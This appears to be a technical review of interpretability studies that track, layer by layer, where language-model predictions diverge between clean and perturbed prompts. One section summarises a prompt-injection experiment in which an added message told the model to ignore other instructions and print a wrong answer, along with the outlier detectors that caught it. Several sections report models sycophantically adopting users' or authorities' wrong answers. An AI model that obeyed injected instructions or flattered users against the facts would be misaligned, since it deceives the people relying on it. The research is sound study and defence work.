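For the same reason, an index that covers the last layers already includes the outcome, or something close to it, so it isn't predicting the flip from an early sign. AUCs of 0.56 to 0.68 are low for such an index. Checking whether the two top-1 tokens differ at the last layer should identify most flips, except where two answers begin with the same digit. A fairer test would calculate the CAI from only the first half of the network.

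Han and colleagues' printed formula omits the normalisation, which could also contribute to the growing ratio. If their code omits it too and the residual vectors get longer with depth, the JSD moves towards zero for pairs with the same top-1 token and towards its maximum for other pairs. The ratio between the two groups could then grow even if the normalised readings of the two runs moved no further apart.

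### Other reasons why flips might diverge earlier

The difference of about two layers may come from the mix of edits. Rephrased numbers cause more flips than name swaps, and they can also change the number of tokens, which may make the predictions diverge earlier. Suppose 100 name swaps diverge at layer 14 on average and 25 of them flip, while 100 rephrased numbers diverge at layer 10 on average and 50 of them flip. Even if depth and flipping are unrelated within each kind of edit, the pairs that flip will diverge at layer 11.3 on average and the other pairs at layer 12.4. Comparing the two groups separately for each kind of edit would remove this effect.

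Zhu and colleagues introduced typing errors and measured how much the errors broke words into unusual fragments. Across 4,160 examples, this fragmentation was the strongest single predictor of a flip, and it remained a predictor after they controlled for the change in token count. Calculating fragmentation requires only the text and the tokenizer, without running the model. The first divergence layer would be more useful if it improved on predictions from such simple features.

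The model's written solution is a more serious problem. It comes before the answer token, and it is more likely to contain a wrong number in flips than in other pairs. Flips would then tend to diverge at an earlier layer at that token, regardless of the layer where the edit caused the mistake.

Teacher forcing would test this explanation. If flips still diverged earlier when both runs received the clean run's solution, differences between the written solutions could not be the reason.

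Accidental mismatches could also produce a gap of this size. In a very deep network, accidental mismatch rates of 11% per layer for flips and 8.6% for other pairs would reproduce Mistral's averages of 9.1 and 11.6. Flips may well have the higher rate, because their margins are probably smaller. Mistral's average for flips also falls in the first third of the network, where the lens is least reliable.

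However, the AUC could understate how well the first divergence layer separates flips from other pairs. If the other pairs include every pair that isn't a flip, some have two different wrong answers, and in others the edit corrected a mistake. The answer changed in those pairs too, so they may diverge as early as flips do. Comparing flips only with pairs that stayed correct would show whether these cases reduce the AUC.

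### Following the answer through paraphrases

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, compared scores for particular answers instead of top-1 tokens. They trained a small model to paraphrase factual questions so that the meaning stays the same but other models answer incorrectly. They counted an error only if the other model had answered the original question correctly and a language model judged the paraphrase equivalent. On a dataset of simple factual questions, a single paraphrase caused an error in 34.8% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B, and at least one of five did in 71.1%. For GPT-5, the figures were 9.9% and 26.0%.

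They then decoded every layer for three of these errors and calculated the log ratio of the correct answer to the incorrect one, the same score as in *Layer of Truth*. They used the first token of each answer, and the incorrect answer was the one the model gave to the paraphrase. Two of the errors came from different paraphrases of the same question, which changed the answer from "Greek" to "film" and to "English". In the third, the answer changed from "spanish" to "unknown".

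The original and the paraphrase had similar scores in the early and middle layers, but their scores diverged in the later ones. Yu and colleagues conclude that the paraphrases are associated with a late shift in preference rather than a complete disruption of early processing. They present the readings as diagnostic evidence and do not claim to have found the cause.

They chose three cases in which the model answers the original prompt correctly and the paraphrase incorrectly, so the predictions must differ at the final layer. The small difference before that layer is more informative. But the logit lens tends to show small differences in early layers and large ones near the output, as Chlenski and colleagues found when they removed sentences from prompts, so the late shift may partly reflect what the lens can decode. Repeating the three cases with a Jacobian lens would help test this, although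 three examples, two of them from the same question, are still very few.

These cases are consistent with the mid-network mismatches that Han and colleagues report. A top-1 comparison counts a mismatch whenever the two runs' top tokens differ, while the log ratio compares only the two answers. Two runs can have different top-1 tokens at layer 10 and still favour "Greek" over "film" by the same amount.

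### Changing the answer labels

Changing the labels of a multiple-choice question from A, B, C, D to 1, 2, 3, 4 also leaves its meaning unchanged. *The Hard Decision Layer* tested this change on 100 science questions, using the logit lens. At each layer, it recorded how the label the model eventually chose ranked among the four. It defined the decision layer as the layer where that label's average rank improved most.

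The decision layer stayed the same with letters, Arabic numerals and Roman numerals. It was layer 25 of 36 in Qwen3-4B-Instruct and layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. What the lens could read around that layer did change, though. The table gives the accuracy of its top-ranked label:

| Model and labels | Before the decision layer | From the decision layer on | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
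| Qwen, letters | 31% | 70% | 72% |
| Qwen, Arabic numerals | 31% | 73% | 75% |
| Qwen, Roman numerals | 27% | 57% | 77% |
| Llama, letters | 28% | 59% | 74% |
| Llama, Arabic numerals | 43% | 68% | 71% |
| Llama, Roman numerals | 42% | 56% | 73% |

With Roman numerals, Qwen's accuracy rose gradually after layer 25 instead of jumping, although its final accuracy was slightly higher than with the other labels. Comparing a prompt that uses Roman numerals with one that uses other labels could therefore show different choices for several layers after the decision layer, even when the final choices agree. One would also have to match labels by position, because "A" and "1" are different tokens even when they mark the same option.

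Before the decision layer, the ranking fluctuated and accuracy was mostly near the 25% expected by chance. If the top-ranked option were random and independent in the two runs, it would differ between them at three out of four layers. The first mismatch would usually come in the first or second layer, whatever the edit did. If the final choices differed, the sustained divergence layer would tend to fall near the decision layer. Both results would reflect the model's usual decision depth more than the effect of the edit.

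On average, Han and colleagues' Llama-3 pairs first diverged at about layers 13 to 15, before the decision layer of 18 in Llama-3.1. Their Mistral pairs diverged at about layers 9 to 12, before the decision layer of 20 in a later version of Mistral. This suggests that many of the first mismatches were not between final answers. However, the tasks differ, because one set of models chose a label directly and the other wrote out a solution first. In a brief test on GSM8K, *The Hard Decision Layer* did find that Qwen's top-1 token stabilised around layer 25 at each of four positions in the generated solution, from the 10th token to the 200th.

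### One question in three prompt formats

When Sandoval asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was wrong in all 1,000 runs with a question-and-answer format, in 95% of runs with its official chat template, and in none with a simple format ending in "Answer:". The runs repeated the same question at a temperature of zero, so they were not independent tests.

At layer 25, the model's top-1 token in the simple format is "9", which begins both 9.8 and 9.11, so the mismatch there does not show that the model had chosen the correct number. The reported probability of that token is 22.2% in the text but 58.5% in the accompanying figure.

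The result also may not extend to other numbers. Of four other pairs, the model answered three correctly in both formats. On the fourth, 10.9 and 10.11, it failed in the question-and-answer format and gave an unclear answer in the simple format. The layer 25 result therefore comes from only one question. A repair at layer 10 also changed the answer, which suggests that the relevant difference between the runs existed well before layer 25.

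### Typing errors and words split into letters

The effect of a typo depends heavily on the token position at which the two runs are compared. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that a typo sharply changes the internal vectors at the edited token, but that the effect fades within a few positions. The runs can therefore differ greatly at the misspelt word and very little at the end of the prompt.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether models recover the intended word from a misspelling. They swapped, deleted or inserted a letter in words that normally form a single token, which usually split the word into several tokens. They decoded the vector at each word's last token in Llama2-7B. The usual logit lens would show the predicted next word, so they used the model's input embeddings instead of $W_U$ to look for the current word.

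The correct spelling began to appear after the fourth layer. The share of misspelled words that decoded to the correct word peaked at about 40% around layer 15, and 66% of them did so in at least one layer. When Kaplan and colleagues split correctly spelled words into pieces, over 80% decoded to the correct word at the peak and 93.2% did so in at least one layer. The share declined after the peak, possibly because the vectors began to represent the next word instead.

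For these recovered words, the difference between the clean and perturbed runs starts at the embedding and shrinks in the middle layers. With this kind of readout, the first divergence layer at the misspelt word would be near the bottom of the network whether or not the model recovered the word, so it couldn't distinguish a harmless typo from a harmful one. The layer where the runs agree again would be more useful.

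*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, by Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), suggests that the depth of this recovery matters. They gave models ordinary questions one character at a time, which changes every token without changing the text. At each layer, they measured the share of the original tokens that appeared among the five highest-ranked tokens at any position. These are the results on a set of easy science questions, with the highest recovery at any layer:

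| Model | Accuracy with normal tokens | Change with single characters | Highest recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

Llama recovered more tokens than Qwen but lost far more accuracy, so the highest recovery does not explain the differences between these models. Llama recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the rest from the middle of the network onwards, while Gemma recovered most tokens in its early layers. Yang and colleagues found that early recovery correlated strongly with robustness within a model family, but they could not explain the differences between families. Llama was also the smallest of the three models, which may account for part of its loss.

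Zhu and colleagues found that typing errors in a tenth of the words reduced Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, from 84.5% to 70.6% when they replaced letters with neighbouring keys, and to 56.9% when they swapped adjacent letters. With filler words, accuracy was 84.0%. Zhu and colleagues did not use a lens, but they measured each layer's attention to the tokens affected by the errors. In Llama-3.1-8B, this attention peaked in the middle layers and again near the end, so the misspelt words may continue to affect later positions well after the layers where Kaplan and colleagues found that Llama2-7B had recovered many of them.

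## Experiments with prompts that push the model towards another answer

A false example or a user's mistaken opinion pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. Researchers can therefore track the correct answer and that wrong answer through the layers, instead of looking for the first layer where the two runs' top-1 tokens differ. Three studies have done this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the divergence points they report are within a few layers of one another. However, the model's prediction also settles at about that depth when nothing in the prompt is misleading, which makes the results harder to interpret.

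### False examples and critical layers

In the experiments behind the half-gap rule, Halawi and colleagues used 11 models and 14 text classification datasets. They made the incorrect labels by replacing each correct label with the next one in a fixed cycle. In a news dataset, for example, every story about world affairs might be labeled "Sports" and every sports story "Business".

GPT-J, a 28-layer model, was 28 percentage points less accurate after 40 examples with false labels than after 40 with correct ones. The model was imitating the examples and not just making random errors. On datasets with more than two labels, it chose the shifted label about twice as often after 40 examples as at the start.

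In the early layers, lens readings were about equally accurate in both conditions, but after that their accuracy diverged. Halawi and colleagues call the layers where this happens critical layers and locate them with the half-gap rule. In GPT-J, accuracy diverged between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets. It diverged at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and at layers 13 to 17 in Llama-2-7B.

Accuracy with false labels fell after the critical layers, so decoding the model early gave better answers. Halawi and colleagues call this pattern overthinking. Stopping GPT-J after layer 16 raised its average accuracy with false labels from 37.4% to 47.7%, and lowered its accuracy with correct labels only from 65.5% to 64.0%. The benefit varied a lot between models. In GPT-NeoX-20B, early stopping raised accuracy with false labels by only 0.9 points, less than the standard error of about 1.5.

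The pattern also appears with the tuned lens. Belrose and colleagues used it to repeat the experiment on BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models. Accuracy with false labels again peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer.

The depth of the critical layers is harder to interpret. Halawi and colleagues also tracked the total probability the lens gave to the set of labels, and the accuracy gap emerged as that probability rose. The critical layer may therefore be where the labels become readable, and the false examples could have influenced the model earlier without any visible effect. The wording of the prompt also matters. On a dataset of film reviews, accuracy with false labels rose and then fell in only ten of 15 prompt formats.

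Another test used the same film reviews but replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". With false examples, early decoding was more accurate than chance for the original labels but not for the letters. The early predictions therefore seem to depend on the ordinary meaning of the label words, which the false examples have not yet overridden.

A correct answer can also appear and then disappear on individual questions. *CoRect* (2026) applied the logit lens to 500 questions involving knowledge conflicts, where the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. In 154 cases, the correct answer appeared in the intermediate layers and disappeared later. In another 128, it remained dominant until the last layer.

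In a quarter of the cases, the predictions would thus diverge at the very end of the network. But *CoRect* describes multiplying each layer's vector directly by $W_U$. If the code skips the final normalisation at every layer except the last, some of these sudden changes could come from the readout.

Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, use early stopping as a safeguard. For classification tasks, they decode each layer, restrict the probabilities to the allowed labels, and answer as soon as one label's probability reaches a threshold $\lambda$. If no label reaches it at any layer, the model answers the question without the prompt's examples. The exit layer can differ from prompt to prompt, and the method doesn't need a clean copy of the prompt for comparison.

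Wynn and colleagues choose $\lambda$ on a calibration set, so that using the context lowers accuracy by at most a chosen amount compared with ignoring it. The loss is 1 when the context turns a right answer into a wrong one, −1 when it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. Earlier methods set negative losses to zero. If the context corrects 20 answers in 100 and makes 10 right answers wrong, the average loss is −0.10, a clear benefit. With negative losses set to zero, the average becomes 0.10, which would exceed a limit of 0.05. Wynn and colleagues instead rescale the loss and the limit together, from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1, which preserves the benefit.

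Overthinking occurred on all nine tasks, and the method kept the loss within the limit while running more than 50% faster than previous approaches. The limit is guaranteed only if new prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration set, so a new kind of misleading context could still cause larger losses.

### A user's mistaken opinion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Wang and colleagues measured it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. The plain prompt contained only the question and an instruction to answer with a letter. The altered prompt began with a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", always naming a wrong option. Across seven models, the answer matched the user's 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

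To find where the opinion takes effect, they computed the rescaled candidate score defined earlier, which they call the Decision Score, for the correct option and the one the user suggested. In the first ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores were similar with and without the opinion, and neither option had a strong lead. The conditions separated at layers 16 to 19. The scores increasingly favoured the correct option with the plain prompt and favoured the user's option with the altered one.

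When the prompt included the opinion, the correct option did not gain a strong lead at any layer. This differs from the overthinking in GPT-J, where accuracy rose before it fell. Wang and colleagues' curves fit better with the opinion preventing the correct answer from emerging than with their description of it as overriding learned knowledge.

The KL divergence between the two conditions stayed negligible through the early and middle layers and rose only near the end. One passage of the paper puts the peak at about layer 23, as mentioned earlier, but another puts it at layer 32, the last layer. A separate comparison of first-person and third-person opinions supports layer 32, because the divergence there was negligible until about layer 24 and highest at the final layer.

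The answer for this model therefore ranges from layer 16 to layer 32, depending on the criterion. A peak at layer 32 gives no information about depth, because the reading at that layer is the model's output.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied the same model but kept only the questions that it answered correctly on its own and incorrectly when the prompt included the user's opinion. Both prompts ended with the start of an answer, "I believe the answer is (", so that the next token would be a letter. The researchers applied the softmax to the four letters alone.

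All four answer letters stayed near 25% until layer 16, counting from 0. After that, the correct letter rose sharply in the plain run, and the user's letter rose sharply in the run that included the user's opinion. Interventions in the same study suggest that the opinion already affects the last token from about layer 12, in a form that the lens cannot decode.

### Hints from people with authority

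Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, tested whether it matters who gives the wrong answer. After each medical licensing question, they added a hint naming the same wrong option but attributed it to people ranging from a first-year medical student to a board-certified physician. Without a hint, accuracy was roughly 60%. The physician's hint reduced it to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B, and hints from less qualified people reduced it less.

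Their criterion, the peak layer, is the first layer from which the hinted option stays ahead of the correct one by at least 0.05:

$$\ell_{\text{peak}} = \min\{\ell : P_k(\text{hinted}) - P_k(\text{correct}) \geq 0.05 \text{ for every } k \geq \ell\}.$$

For the physician's hint, this gave layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen. The formula compares two answers within the perturbed run, so it can miss a difference between the runs. If the correct option leads by 0.6 in the clean run and by only 0.1 in the perturbed run, the hint has had a large effect, but there is no peak layer.

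Averaging can also hide a crossing. In Gemma's average curves, the hinted option never overtook the correct one when the hint came from someone less qualified than the physician. Such hints still changed some answers, including 291 when the hint came from the chief resident, but these cases were a minority, so the average curves show no crossing.

Wang and colleagues found almost no effect of authority. When users described themselves as beginners or experts, agreement changed by at most 4.4% within any model. At least two differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question and had users describe their own expertise, whereas Joswin and colleagues put the hint after the options and attributed it to a third person.

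### Opinions followed by written reasoning

A model that reasons in writing before it answers can change its preferred answer after the prompt has ended. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, using questions with a correct answer and questions without one, such as moral dilemmas. Some prompts contained a suggestion from the user and others a suggestion from a Stanford professor. The model either answered directly or reasoned first.

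Reasoning usually reduced sycophancy. Of the questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly without a suggestion, the professor's wrong answer changed the result for 83.9% when the model answered directly and 20.7% when it reasoned. But reasoning raised the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 16.0% to 25.1%.

Feng and colleagues trained a tuned lens for each of three open models and measured

$$\Delta L_\ell = z_\ell(t_u) - z_\ell(t_s),$$

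where $t_u$ is the model's answer without the suggestion and $t_s$ is the suggested one. At the first token of the response, $\Delta L$ was close to zero in the early and middle layers without a suggestion, and then rose steeply in favour of $t_u$. With a suggestion, the last layer leaned towards $t_s$. The instruction to reason made $\Delta L$ higher even before the model had written anything.

A tuned lens tends to show the eventual answer early, so the flat early section, where it shows no preference, is less likely to be due entirely to a poor readout. However, the lens was trained on ordinary web text, so it may not have learned to predict answer letters well.

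They then divided each written solution into ten equal parts and took readings at the end of each. In responses that followed the suggestion both with and without reasoning, the preference for $t_s$ grew steadily. In others, the model first favoured the suggestion and then moved away from it, or started with its own answer and then switched to the suggested one.

Comparing only the first token would count a response as divergent even if it later recovers, and could miss one that starts correctly but reaches the wrong answer. Feng and colleagues grouped the responses by their final answers, so the last readings had to match those answers, and the gradual change before them is the more useful result.

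### Instructions not to use a word

An instruction can also push the model away from the right answer. Rana ran 2,500 prompts with and without an instruction forbidding the obvious answer, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still used the forbidden word on 624 of them. These count as failures, so a difference between the two runs is usually the desired result in this experiment.

Rana compared prompts where the word was similarly likely without the instruction. On those where it had a probability of at least 0.8, the lens readings at the last layer were:

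| Outcome with the instruction | Probability without it | Probability with it |
|---|---|---|
| The model avoids the word | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| The model uses the word | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The probability of the word was near zero in every condition up to layer 21, counting from 0. The curves separated in layers 22 to 27. With the instruction in the prompt, the probability peaked at about layer 25 and then fell in cases where the model followed the instruction, but kept rising in cases where it failed to. Without the instruction, the probability rose almost identically in both groups.

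These layers are better evidence of where successful and failed runs separate than of where the instruction first takes effect. Before layer 22, the forbidden word's probability was so low that even a large relative change would be invisible on the graph. The log ratio between the probabilities of the forbidden word and an acceptable alternative might show the runs separating earlier. Rana acknowledges that part of the final gap follows from the definition of failure, which requires the model to give the forbidden word a high probability.

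Rana also estimated how much each component of the late layers adds to the word's final logit. In the last layer, the MLP added 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. The MLP therefore accounts for most of the difference between failures and successes in that layer.

### News rewritten in another style

Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, asked three models whether news articles were real or fake, then repeated the question with copies that kept the facts but changed the style. In one set of tests, fake stories were rewritten to read like CNN or *The New York Times*, and real ones to read like tabloids. The models answered A or B. Which letter meant "real" varied between articles but stayed the same for all versions of one article.

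In the two 32-layer models, accuracy on the original articles was near zero until about layer 22. Guessing between two options would give about 50%, so the top-1 token was rarely an answer letter. Singh and colleagues confirm that in the middle layers it was often an ordinary word. The first top-1 mismatch between an article and its rewritten copy could therefore easily involve two irrelevant words.

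They compared the versions by accuracy and by expected calibration error (ECE), which measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. They sorted the predictions into ten groups by confidence, then averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, weighting each group by its size. If a model is 90% confident in every answer and correct 60% of the time, its ECE is 0.3.

On one dataset, Llama-3-8B was 86.9% accurate on the original articles, with an ECE of only 0.016. The strongest style attack reduced its accuracy to 37.1%, which is worse than guessing. The models remained about as confident as before, and the attacks raised the ECE by an average of 0.23 to 0.35 across the three models and three datasets.

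A second set of rewrites separated the effect of style from the effect of rewriting itself. Neutral and objective versions changed the ECE by −0.03 to 0.10, and their curves followed those of the originals through the upper layers. Sensational and emotional versions raised the ECE by 0.22 to 0.40, and their curves diverged from the originals in the upper layers. Neutral rewriting therefore serves as a baseline, as harmless edits do, even though it can replace most of the words in an article.

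Both measures are averages over many articles, so neutral rewriting might still have changed individual answers in both directions. Singh and colleagues note that sensational text might disrupt any task simply because it is unusual, and suggest testing this by asking the models to identify the topic of the same rewritten articles. GPT-3.5 wrote all of the neutral and sensational versions, so the result may partly reflect how that model writes.

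### Detecting injected instructions from all the layers

To look for misleading content, Belrose and colleagues ran Pythia 12B on nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added message telling it to ignore other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. For every prompt, they recorded the tuned lens's log probability for each option at each layer. With four options and 36 layers, this gives about 144 numbers, which they treated as a single description of the prompt instead of choosing a divergence layer.

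They fitted two standard outlier detectors to normal prompts only, then tested whether injected prompts stood out. As a baseline, they measured how unusual the model's internal vector was at one middle layer. The table gives the AUC, using the local outlier factor as the detector for both lenses.

| Task | Accuracy, normal → injected | Tuned lens | Logit lens | One middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
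| BoolQ | 67.1% → 0% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 54.3% → 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 54.3% → 0% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 60.7% → 6.5% | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 82.9% → 49.1% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.5% → 24.7% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Easy | 72.8% → 31.7% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| MC TACO | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1 score) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 95.5% → 62.6% | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

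The tuned lens detected the injections almost perfectly on five tasks. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to the attack's success, since detection was best where accuracy fell well below chance. This explanation fits four of the five tasks. On the fifth, SST-2, detection was perfect even though accuracy fell only to about chance. The explanation also doesn't fit MC TACO, where the attack was very effective but the tuned lens did poorly.

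The single middle layer matched the tuned lens on those five tasks, and the tuned lens was clearly better only on ARC-Challenge. Detecting an injection therefore doesn't usually require the full series of predictions. All the injected prompts used nearly the same sentence, and any unexpected sentence might make a prompt look unusual. Adding a harmless sentence of similar length would show whether the detectors respond to the attack itself.

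### Why the depths are hard to compare

The next table converts the layer numbers in the main results to count from 1. The ranges for Joswin and colleagues cover both cases, since their numbering may start at 0 or 1.

| Study | Model | What happens at this depth | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B | Half the final accuracy gap | 9 of 32 | 28% |
| Halawi and colleagues | GPT-J | Half the final accuracy gap | 13–14 of 28 | 46–50% |
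| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Decision Scores separate | 16–19 of 32 | 50–59% |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Answer letters leave chance level | 18 of 32 | 56% |
| Joswin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Hinted answer takes a lasting lead | 17–18 of 32 | 53–56% |
| Joswin and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | Hinted answer takes a lasting lead | 28–29 of 42 | 67–69% |
| Joswin and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Hinted answer takes a lasting lead | 29–30 of 36 | 81–83% |
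| Singh and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B | Answer letter becomes readable | About 22 of 32 | 69% |
| Rana | Qwen2.5-7B | Obeying and failing separate | 23–28 of 28 | 82–100% |

The three studies of Llama-3.1-8B agree closely on the layer, although their questions and criteria differ. *The Hard Decision Layer* found that this model's prediction settles on an answer label at layer 18 even when the prompt contains no misleading content. The studies may therefore agree because that is where its prediction normally settles.

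Part of the variation between models probably has the same cause. The hinted answer took the lead much later in Qwen3-8B than in Llama, but this may simply be because answers become readable later in Qwen3-8B. Differences in criteria add further variation. Han and colleagues found that flips in Llama-3-8B, which also has 32 layers, occurred at layer 13 on average. This is earlier than any of the Llama results in the table, probably because their criterion counts every top-1 mismatch.

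Most of these depths also come from curves averaged over many prompts, which may not describe any single pair. Suppose 51% of pairs diverge at layer 12 and the rest at layer 24, with equal final gaps. The half-gap rule gives layer 12. If the share falls to 49%, the rule gives layer 24, although only 2% of the pairs have changed. The choice of prompts matters for the same reason. Chen and colleagues kept only questions where the opinion changed the answer, while Halawi and colleagues averaged over all their prompts.

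Measuring how many layers after the clean run's answer becomes readable each divergence occurs can make the results more comparable. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, this delay is about zero, because the probabilities of the correct letter and the user's letter start to rise at the same layer in their respective runs. In Rana's experiment, the forbidden word's probability starts to rise at layer 22 in both runs. When the model obeys, that probability starts to fall only after about layer 25. This delay of about three layers suggests that the model first moves towards the obvious word and then suppresses it.

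## Comparing hidden states instead of decoded predictions

All the criteria so far decode the residual vectors, often called hidden states, before comparing them. Comparing the vectors directly avoids the errors of the lens. However, it shows where the hidden states diverge rather than where the decoded predictions do, and these depths often differ.

### Cosine distance

The cosine distance between the two runs' vectors at layer $\ell$ is

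$$d_\ell = 1 - \frac{h_\ell \cdot h'_\ell}{\|h_\ell\|\,\|h'_\ell\|}.$$

Cosine distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Their lengths have no effect.

In the earlier two-layer example, the vectors after layer 1 were $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and the lens decoded both as "Paris". Their cosine distance is 1, so comparing them directly shows a difference that the decoded predictions don't. Conversely, the vectors $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a distance of only 0.02, but the lens decodes them differently if only the second entry determines whether the prediction is "Paris" or "Lyon".

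At a token that both prompts share, the distance rises above zero as soon as attention carries over any effect of the edit, often in an early layer. Most studies therefore report the size of the distance at every layer, but these values are hard to interpret without a baseline. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last vectors of different prompts. Their cosine similarity, which is one minus the distance, averaged about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model but about 0.8 in a Pythia model. A similarity of 0.8 between a clean and a perturbed run would therefore show that the runs are closely related in the Llama model, but in the Pythia model it would be typical of different prompts.

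A few entries of the hidden state vectors can also dominate the similarity between them. According to *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), one to five entries account for most of the variation in similarity, although the models' behaviour did not depend mainly on them. Standardising every entry before comparing the vectors reduces the influence of these few.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole sets of vectors. Let $X$ contain the clean run's vectors at one layer, with one row per token, and let $X'$ contain the perturbed run's. After subtracting the mean of each column,

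$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, X') = \frac{\|X'^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|X'^{\top}X'\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is high, with a maximum of 1, when tokens that have similar vectors in one run also have similar vectors in the other.

Rotating or rescaling all the vectors of one run leaves CKA unchanged. So does adding the same vector to every row, because the formula subtracts the column means. If a user's remark shifted every token's hidden state by the same vector towards "Lyon", CKA would stay at 1. CKA also needs many rows, so it can't compare a single pair of prompts at one readout position.

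*The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) used CKA to measure how system prompts (instructions placed before the user's message) affect 17 models. The paper proves that for small changes, the drop in CKA is proportional to the square of the change, so halving the change cuts the drop to about a quarter. Usama and Chang counted a layer as changed if its CKA fell below 0.95. Comparing two halves of the data under identical prompts gave a CKA of 0.997 ± 0.003, so the threshold is about 16 standard deviations lower, not the 300 they state.

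In the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a persona changed 50.3% of the layers on average, formatting instructions 44.5% and safety instructions 7.3%. The safety instructions did not differ significantly from minimal instructions, which work much like harmless edits and changed 4.9%. The test questions covered general subjects, so the safety instructions may rarely have applied.

### One word in two contexts

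*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* offers the most direct comparison of hidden states with lens readings. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra gave three models pairs of sentences that use the same word in different senses. Each model processed 156 to 167 pairs with unrelated meanings, such as a river "bank" and a financial "bank", and 86 to 94 with related ones, such as the animal and the computer "mouse". At the ambiguous word, the researchers measured the cosine distance between the hidden states, the cosine distance between the decoded logits, and the KL divergence between the decoded predictions.

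The table gives the results for unrelated meanings. GPT-2's figures are means and the others are medians. Some KL values in the larger models were infinite, so the researchers ranked each pair's layers from 0 (lowest KL) to 1 (highest).

| Model | Measure | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 117M | Hidden-state distance | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| | KL | 2.08 | 10.70 | 16.45 |
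| Llama-3.2-3B | Hidden-state distance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| | Logit distance | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| | KL rank | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Hidden-state distance | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| | KL rank | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

In all three models, the hidden states were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partly back together, while the KL divergence kept growing and peaked in the final layers. Words with related meanings gave nearly the same pattern. Scott and colleagues conclude that the late layers still carry the distinction, but in a form that cosine distance measures poorly. Swapping the late vectors also swapped most of the predictions, which supports this conclusion.

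In Llama and Qwen, the cosine distance between the logits also fell in the late layers, and only the KL divergence kept rising, so decoding into the vocabulary does not by itself explain the change. Cosine distance gives equal weight to every token's logit, including thousands of tokens the model would never choose, whereas KL divergence depends mostly on the likely tokens.

Unlike cosine distance, KL divergence depends on the size of the logits, so skipping the final normalisation can distort it. Scott and colleagues describe multiplying the hidden states by $W_U$ but don't mention normalising them first. If they skipped that step, longer vectors in later layers would raise the KL divergence even if their directions stayed the same.

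GPT-2's late average of 16.45 makes this plausible. With natural logarithms, it means that tokens that are likely in one context are typically more than ten million times less likely in the other. That is extreme for a small model predicting the word after "bank", so the late peak needs checking with normalised readings.

### How far the ambiguous-word result extends

Scott and colleagues kept only pairs whose next-token predictions had a KL divergence above 0.5. This guaranteed some difference at the output, but not that the difference would grow from layer to layer.

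It is also unclear from their published sentences where they measured it. A model processes "pen" identically in "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", because the sentences differ only after that word. All three measures must be zero at "pen", yet the pair passed the selection for all three models. They may have applied the selection rule at a later position, such as the end of the sentence. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the meaning of "bank" also becomes clear only after the word, so any difference at "bank" must come from the words before it in each sentence.

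As a control, they compared the same word in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama-3.2-3B, the only model they tested this way, the median hidden-state distances were:

| Pairs | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words | 0.483 | 0.546 | 0.482 |
| Reordered sentences | 0.113 | 0.223 | 0.190 |

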